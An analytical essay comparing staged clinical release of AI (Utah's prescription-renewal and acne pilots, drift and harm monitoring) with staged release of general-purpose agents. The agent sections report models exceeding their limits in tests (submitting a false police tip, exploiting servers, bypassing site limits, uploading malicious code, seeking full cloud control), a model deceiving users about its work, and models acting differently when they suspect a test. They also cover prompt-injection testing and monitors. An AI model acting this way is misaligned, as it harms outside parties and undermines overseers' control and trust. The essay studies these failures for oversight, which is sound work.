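The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare. In that phase a physician approves each renewal first, so the published results can't show what happens without that approval. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* nevertheless describes the agent as renewing prescriptions autonomously. The agreement's initial 12 months ran to October 2026, and continuing beyond that required a new decision by the state.

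### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the agent was available to patients. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a physician may adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

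The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch, that the agent makes its own assessment at every renewal, and that a physician reviews every decision in phase one. It concludes that the pilot is "already operating safely at the standard of care". The state offered to share data on agreement rates and escalations with the board.

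The state had a good reason not to stop phase one, but that reason does not extend to the later phases. The state said physician review made the pilot safe, and the pilot's purpose is to remove most of that review. The board's case is also incomplete, because it compares the agent with a careful reassessment by a physician, which many ordinary renewals don't get. Nobody has published a comparison, randomised or otherwise, of the agent's renewals with ordinary ones in Utah.

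The board and the office have since formed a joint working group. The board's members also review new proposals, which addresses part of their complaint about consultation.

### How much of the medical record the agent needs

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not the laboratory results, diagnoses or doctors' notes in a full medical record. A hospital may have found that a patient's kidneys are failing while the old prescription still looks active. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether the agent should have access to the full record before it renews a drug. It sets out three options:

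- *Require it.* Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record or arranging a free video visit with a clinician.
- *Encourage it.* Doctronic would recommend retrieving the record or having the visit, and record the reasons of patients who decline.
- *Change nothing.*

The office recommended encouragement rather than a strict requirement. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a requirement could exclude the people the service might help most. The office also argued that ordinary renewals often rely on incomplete information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue with limited review, and a Utah pharmacist can sometimes provide an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber.

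The comparison with pharmacists is weak because an emergency refill is temporary and the pharmacist may know the patient. The office acknowledges that these settings offer information the agent lacks, and that a full record matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main use.

Two of the office's other arguments are less convincing. The first is that the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the record would add little. But the same memorandum would require current laboratory values before the agent renews certain blood thinners, and a blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also lists kidney function as relevant to the diabetes drug metformin, which is on the formulary. The second is that physicians review every renewal in phase one, but that protection ends just when the agent would begin to act on incomplete information without prior approval.

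The memorandum also proposes safeguards for higher-risk drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the agent would ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting painkillers and planned procedures. Any positive answer would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that. The agent could not renew short courses of steroids on its own, and long-term prednisone users would need to see a physician at 60 days and every three months after that.

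The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, have since come off the list. Clinical experts had already removed several drugs before launch, so the later removals suggest that one review of a long formulary is not enough. Physician agreement rates would probably not have quickly revealed a problem with either drug if few patients requested it.

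Finally, the office proposed deleting a clause from Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for medical malpractice, and lifting a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Such terms give a company less financial reason to look for errors once physicians no longer check every renewal.

### First prescriptions for acne

Utah has approved more pilots, including one in which an AI system issues a patient's first prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla Health's app, which began prescribing creams and other topical acne treatments to adults in September 2026. The system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose among approved treatment plans. It does not handle severe acne or prescribe tablets.

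A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. If no serious errors occur in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, and if none occur in all 600, it could still be 0.5 per cent.

These limits are looser than Doctronic's, although a first prescription is harder than a renewal because the system also has to recognise the condition. Utah reasons that regulators should ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. A patient can stop using an unsuitable cream, so less evidence is defensible for that type of error. Mistaking another skin disease for acne could have worse consequences, and reviewers looking at the same photographs might make the same mistake. Nolla says that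 clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in earlier use.

Utah also approved August AI to renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness to design pelvic floor therapy for women, but neither pilot had begun by early October 2026. The state told its medical board that it had about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

### Detecting drift

Drift, a distribution shift that develops over time, can make a system less safe after release even if nobody changes its software. For example, older patients with more illnesses may start using the service, a data supplier may change how it records doses, or researchers may discover a new drug interaction.

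The quickest signals come from data available for every request, such as patients' ages, the drugs they ask for, missing records and the share of requests the agent approves. Suppose the agent approves 72 per cent of 1,000 requests in a typical month. Chance alone would usually move that figure by less than 3 percentage points, so a jump to 78 per cent would stand out. Physicians would then need to check whether the agent's decisions had got worse or its patients had become healthier, because the approval rate alone can't distinguish the two.

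Changes in physicians' agreement with the agent are more informative but take longer to detect. If physicians review 50 renewals a month and normally agree with the agent on 91 per cent of them, chance can easily move the monthly figure by 8 points either way, so a single month's reviews might not reveal a fall to 85 per cent. After four months, with 200 reviews, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, and the fall would usually be visible.

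Doctronic's agreement also provides for a language model to review every patient interaction. This covers all renewals instead of a sample, but the reviewing model may miss the same problems as the agent. If both rely on what the patient said in the interview, neither can detect what the patient left out. Physicians can measure this weakness by checking some of the interactions that the model passed as safe against the full medical record.

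### Finding out who was harmed

Doctronic must report complaints and any adverse health outcome it becomes aware of. But a patient who bleeds after a prescription renewal will probably go to an emergency department, whose staff have no particular reason to contact the company. The prescription carries a supervising physician's name, so emergency staff may not know that an AI system generated it, although the agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists. A report of no serious incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than following up every patient and finding none.

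Even a complete list of adverse events would need a comparison group. Suppose 2 per cent of people taking a certain blood thinner have a serious bleed each year, however they renew it. Among 1,000 such people using the agent, about 20 would bleed in a year even if it made no errors. If it wrongly renewed the drug for a few people who should have stopped, reviewers might find 23 bleeds instead of 20, a difference that chance could easily explain. They would have to examine each case to see whether the agent had missed a warning sign. Comparing users with other patients helps only if the groups are alike, but according to the office's own memorandum, users select themselves in unknown ways.

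Public reporting would at least let outsiders check how the state uses the evidence to justify each advance, even where the regulatory agreement sets no pass mark. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for a quarterly public report giving the current phase, the date of each advance and the benchmark results behind it, and how much the system and its reviewers disagree compared with how much humans disagree with each other.

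### When an updated model goes back a stage

Doctronic's agreement provides for "regular updates" to its guidelines and safety settings, and for feeding clinical outcomes back into training. It has no rule for when an updated agent must return to an earlier phase. The office can modify or end the pilot, but the agreement only sets out steps for moving to later phases.

The first update will probably concern the 31 per cent of escalations that physicians considered too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. The state is in no hurry for this change, according to a comment from the office quoted by TechTarget.

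In the results above, the agent escalated 280 of 1,000 requests, 87 of them unnecessarily and 193 correctly. Suppose a looser setting approved half of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. The agent would then approve about 53 more requests. Many patients would get their drugs sooner, but about 10 of those requests, almost a fifth, should have gone to a physician. Physicians would need to review the newly approved requests in particular, because a random sample of all renewals would contain few of them.

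Developers can find many of these cases before release by running the old and new versions on the same stored requests and giving physicians the requests on which the decisions differ. Doctronic has to log every decision point, so the records needed for this should exist. But a new version might ask different questions, and the records won't contain patients' answers to them. A substantial update therefore also needs testing with live patients, with a physician approving each renewal as in phase one.

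Routine updates could follow the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and their tests in advance. A plan for a renewal agent might allow an updated list of drug interactions after testing on stored cases, but require a return to phase one for a new language model or a new type of drug.

These plans apply to devices that the FDA authorises, but the federal status of Utah's systems is uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal program. For now, rules about updates depend mainly on the state's agreements.

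Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford University and a member of Utah's advisory group, has warned of scope creep, in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the original received. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once it has shown that the agent is safe. If the metabolic group had already advanced to a later phase, Utah would need to decide whether the new drugs should join at that phase or start again with full review. Starting again would be more cautious, because earlier renewals of diabetes tablets would not have tested the agent's questions about injections.

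A system may also need to return to an earlier phase because of its results, even if it hasn't been updated. The state could set a rule in advance, such as a return to phase one after a certain number of serious errors in a quarter. The table shows how often two such rules would apply if physicians reviewed 150 random renewals each quarter and recognised every error.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding at least two |
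|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 44% |
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 80% |

Acting on a single error would sometimes return an agent with a low error rate to full physician review. Waiting for two errors would leave an agent that harms one patient in 100 in place more than half the time, at least for that quarter. Acting on a single error seems better for renewals, because after a false alarm physicians would only have to go back to approving each one. Doctronic would need to keep enough physicians available for that. At five minutes per renewal, approving 1,000 a month takes about 83 hours, compared with 4 hours for a 5 per cent sample.

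## Staged release of general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can browse websites, run code, send messages and buy things. Developers also release these agents in stages. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each published accounts of how they do this.

### From internal tests to paying subscribers

GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, reached the public in five steps:

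1. *Tests before internal use.* According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model first had to pass tests of its alignment, which include whether it respects restrictions and stays within its assigned task.
2. *Restricted internal use.* A limited period of use came before OpenAI made the model widely available to employees as a coding agent. Automated monitors checked everything it did with tools and could call in staff to stop a task.
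3. *Selected organisations.* Members of an access programme called Daybreak got the model on 3 September, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had delayed parts of the release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards.
4. *Subscribers and developers.* They were due to get access within days. Large organisations had to switch the model on themselves, according to Fast Company Middle East.
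5. *More independence.* On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, agents that run on Astra around the clock, each with its own cloud computer and browser.

OpenAI's personal AI agents, called dots, can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that only paying users could have one at first, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects a mass-market version eventually. The agents reached the $20-a-month plan on 2 December (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). They are now on by default for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

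Anthropic varies the safeguards on its models as well as the timing of their release. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic initially gave only a handful of organisations access to the first Mythos model because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for general release. It released a public version less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June.

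These steps partly serve different purposes from the clinical stages they resemble. Anthropic vets organisations mainly to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, and the restriction on Mythos has continued through several versions. Subscription tiers limit the number of early users, but paying a higher fee doesn't make someone better at noticing an agent's mistakes.

### The nearest equivalents of the clinical stages

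| Clinical stage | Nearest practice with agents | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on past records | Giving a new model tasks from past user traffic | OpenAI's replay of 54,218 employee tasks |
| Silent mode | Logging an agent's proposed actions on live tasks without carrying them out | None found for an agent, and a partial one for its safety reviewer |
| Clinician-in-the-loop use | Asking users to approve actions | Claude Code and dots |
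| Randomised trial | Assigning users by chance to different levels of supervision | None found |

OpenAI took past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn from each conversation and had Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new one. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor graded the behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

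Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73. With counts this small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.5 per cent of tasks with Sol to 13.6 per cent with Astra, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

This replay is more informative than off-policy evaluation in one respect, because a developer can run a new model on an old task and see what it does. Its weak point is the simulated response. When a judging model compared Astra's simulated turns with the originals, it mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, fairly close to the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart. The replay also covers only one turn, so it does not show how Astra would handle the consequences of its own earlier turns. OpenAI considers the results more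 useful for predicting behaviour inside the company than among customers, whose tasks differ.

Agents are hard to test in silent mode. A sepsis policy whose recommendations are hidden from clinicians can still recommend a dose every four hours, because clinicians keep treating the patient and new data keeps arriving. An agent asked to book a flight has to open the airline's website before it can choose a seat. If it can't carry out any action, the log ends at its first proposed action.

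The partial example is OpenAI's test of Auto-review, a second model that can block an agent's actions. Before launching dots, OpenAI replayed 5,000 past requests from employees' agents to estimate how often Auto-review would deny them and interrupt ordinary work. OpenAI also gave Auto-review 180 cases edited to contain a forbidden action. The replay interrupted no one, but it used stored requests and measured the reviewer rather than the agent.

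**User approval.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. OpenAI instead gives its dots a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when to stop and ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot finds that a television the user bought is now cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves.

A confirmation policy protects the user only if the agent recognises that it should ask. In the clinical stage, by contrast, the software can't skip the doctor. Before OpenAI wrote a separate policy for dots, it tested its standard one in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and other traps. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome.

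| | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model but little to Astra, which already avoided most of the traps. The tests show that an agent told when to ask for permission still sometimes spends money without it. Because the tests were deliberately hard, the measured rates don't apply to ordinary use.

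Neither company appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned users to different levels of supervision. Such a trial would be easier to run than most hospital trials. A developer could randomly assign new subscribers either to approve every action or to rely on automated review, then compare unwanted purchases, deleted files and leaked data between the two groups. If users choose their own level of supervision, those who choose less may also give their agents different work, which could account for some of the difference in results.

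### How closely users check

Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy in February 2026, based on millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that some users may be changing a default setting that never suited them. People who reach 750 sessions are also probably keener on the tool than those who give up early.

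Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often during complex work. They seem to keep supervising the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving every step.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to object when a question seems worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

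Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, then judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
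|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier 11 per cent. In the simulated ward round, physicians missed only 17 per cent of unsafe doses, but they worked under very different conditions. A third of the recommendations shown to the physicians were unsafe, and they had a mannequin patient in front of them. The testers saw one dangerous prompt among many safe ones, in code that wasn't theirs. They also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This supports the concern that clinicians would check less carefully on a ward where unsafe advice was rare.

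Anthropic used these results to justify auto mode, in which the classifier reviews each action instead of the user. Since 14 August, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

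The experiment is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard. It is less complete evidence for the classifier, because the results don't include how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic also didn't compare auto mode with a system that asked people only about the few riskiest actions, which might hold their attention better.

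In Anthropic's data from real use, 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The company's safety systems had done the flagging. Users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. As with the promptly answered sepsis alerts, the comparison can't separate the effect of the mode from the circumstances in which people used it.

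### Tests that reached real websites

Early clinical stages protect patients by keeping the software away from them. Anthropic's tests did not always keep Claude away from the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
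- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- getting around limits in the tool that Claude used to fetch webpages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, informed each agency and briefed the White House.

The false police tip came from an exercise on 18 July. Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the cases. The tip never reached detectives because a filter marked it as spam, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on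 Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

The incident became public in October, about 12 weeks after the model sent the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as responding that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The safeguard that worked belonged to the police website, whose operators did not know they were part of an exercise. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

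Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed over the summer. Those incidents occurred in tests where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository and another attacked a company's website. The models also lacked the released products' cybersecurity safeguards, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do without them.

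In a similar failure at OpenAI, agents in a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks.

These incidents show that testing before release can be riskier than later stages, although it is supposed to be the safest. An agent may have its fewest safeguards during this testing, so safety depends on isolating it properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one remedy, a classifier that detects an unexpected internet connection or an attempt to leave the test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

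### Where the clinical comparison weakens

Testers can define unsafe choices for an insulin policy, which chooses a number of units, and for Doctronic's agent, which can only renew a listed drug or refer the patient. A general-purpose agent can take almost any action its tools allow, so a list of hazards written in advance could easily omit some. For example, when an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode stopped it.

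Users' instructions to a general-purpose agent vary as much as its actions, and a developer can't assume that users will state limits explicitly. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted attacks on targets outside the assignment. It found 60 in 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

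Violations can also become more common when an agent is used for longer. OpenAI tested dots on chains of tasks in which the limits of the agent's authority kept changing. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6 per cent of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7 per cent of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, but testing single tasks would not have revealed the increase.

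Researchers also lack an agreed outcome measure for agents. Diabetes trials can compare time in range and sepsis trials can compare deaths, but harms such as booking the wrong flight, revealing a salary and deleting a backup have no obvious common unit. OpenAI grades unwanted behaviour from 0 to 4 and Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10, both mostly using other models to do the grading. Because their scales and definitions differ, their results would be hard to compare even if they tested the same agent.

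**Attackers** make test statistics less reliable for agents than for dosing policies, because they deliberately search for an agent's weaknesses. In a prompt injection, they place instructions in a webpage or email for the agent to follow. OpenAI sent dots 16,600 malicious emails in simulated inboxes and saw no successful attack. If every future attack were a random draw from the same set, this would put the success rate below about 1 in 5,500, but real attackers change their methods after a failure and reuse whatever works. In a separate test by Gray Swan, a security company, attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario had an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding against Astra and 27 per cent against Sol.

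New versions appear faster than trials can finish. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.1 by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. These gaps of 12 and 10 weeks are shorter than the six-month trial of the Control-IQ insulin pump. A new version is often safer, as Astra's results suggest, but developers can't assume this. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots therefore launched on the older GPT-6 Astra, less than a day after the decision according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

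An AI agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem with no close parallel in dosing software. Clinicians may also change their behaviour when researchers are watching, but a formula for insulin gives the same dose in a trial as at home. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a Claude model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found that Astra's written reasoning referred to being tested in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the maximum. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

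In OpenAI's replay of employee tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so recognition probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. But OpenAI could exclude only cases where Astra stated its suspicion.

Those words aren't always reliable either. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while uploading the malicious package to the real repository. The environment contained clear evidence that the internet connection was real, and the model's actions were consistent with having recognised this. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the connection was real, the model still took offensive actions.

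### The case for learning from use

Software developers have two advantages that hospitals lack, and some of the caution in clinical testing compensates for this. Developers can withdraw a product from everyone almost at once, whereas the maker of a faulty insulin pod has to reach the people wearing it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. Developers can also stop a single task. If OpenAI's monitor detects a possibly unauthorised action in ChatGPT or Codex, it can pause the agent and ask the user to review the action.

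AI developers can also observe far more cases than hospitals can. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in one study of how people use the tool, enough to contain about 40 cases of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. After the summer's incidents, it searched 481 million transcripts. No hospital could review that many past decisions. The transcripts are also more complete than patients' charts, because they record every command, while charts omit much of what happened at the bedside.

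*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supports this view. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident it lists if developers had applied it. However, the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so the sample favours that conclusion.

The police tip shows the limits of both advantages. Anthropic could examine the model's actions, yet about 12 weeks passed before the tip became public. A developer can search millions of transcripts only for problems it has anticipated, and the person harmed may never have used the product. Withdrawing a model doesn't recall the emails it sent or restore the files it deleted.

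Fast release with close monitoring is therefore easiest to defend when an action is reversible and its effects appear in the log. Auto mode already makes this distinction in part, because its classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A developer could stage releases the same way, letting an agent edit backed-up files unsupervised long before letting it send money or contact strangers.
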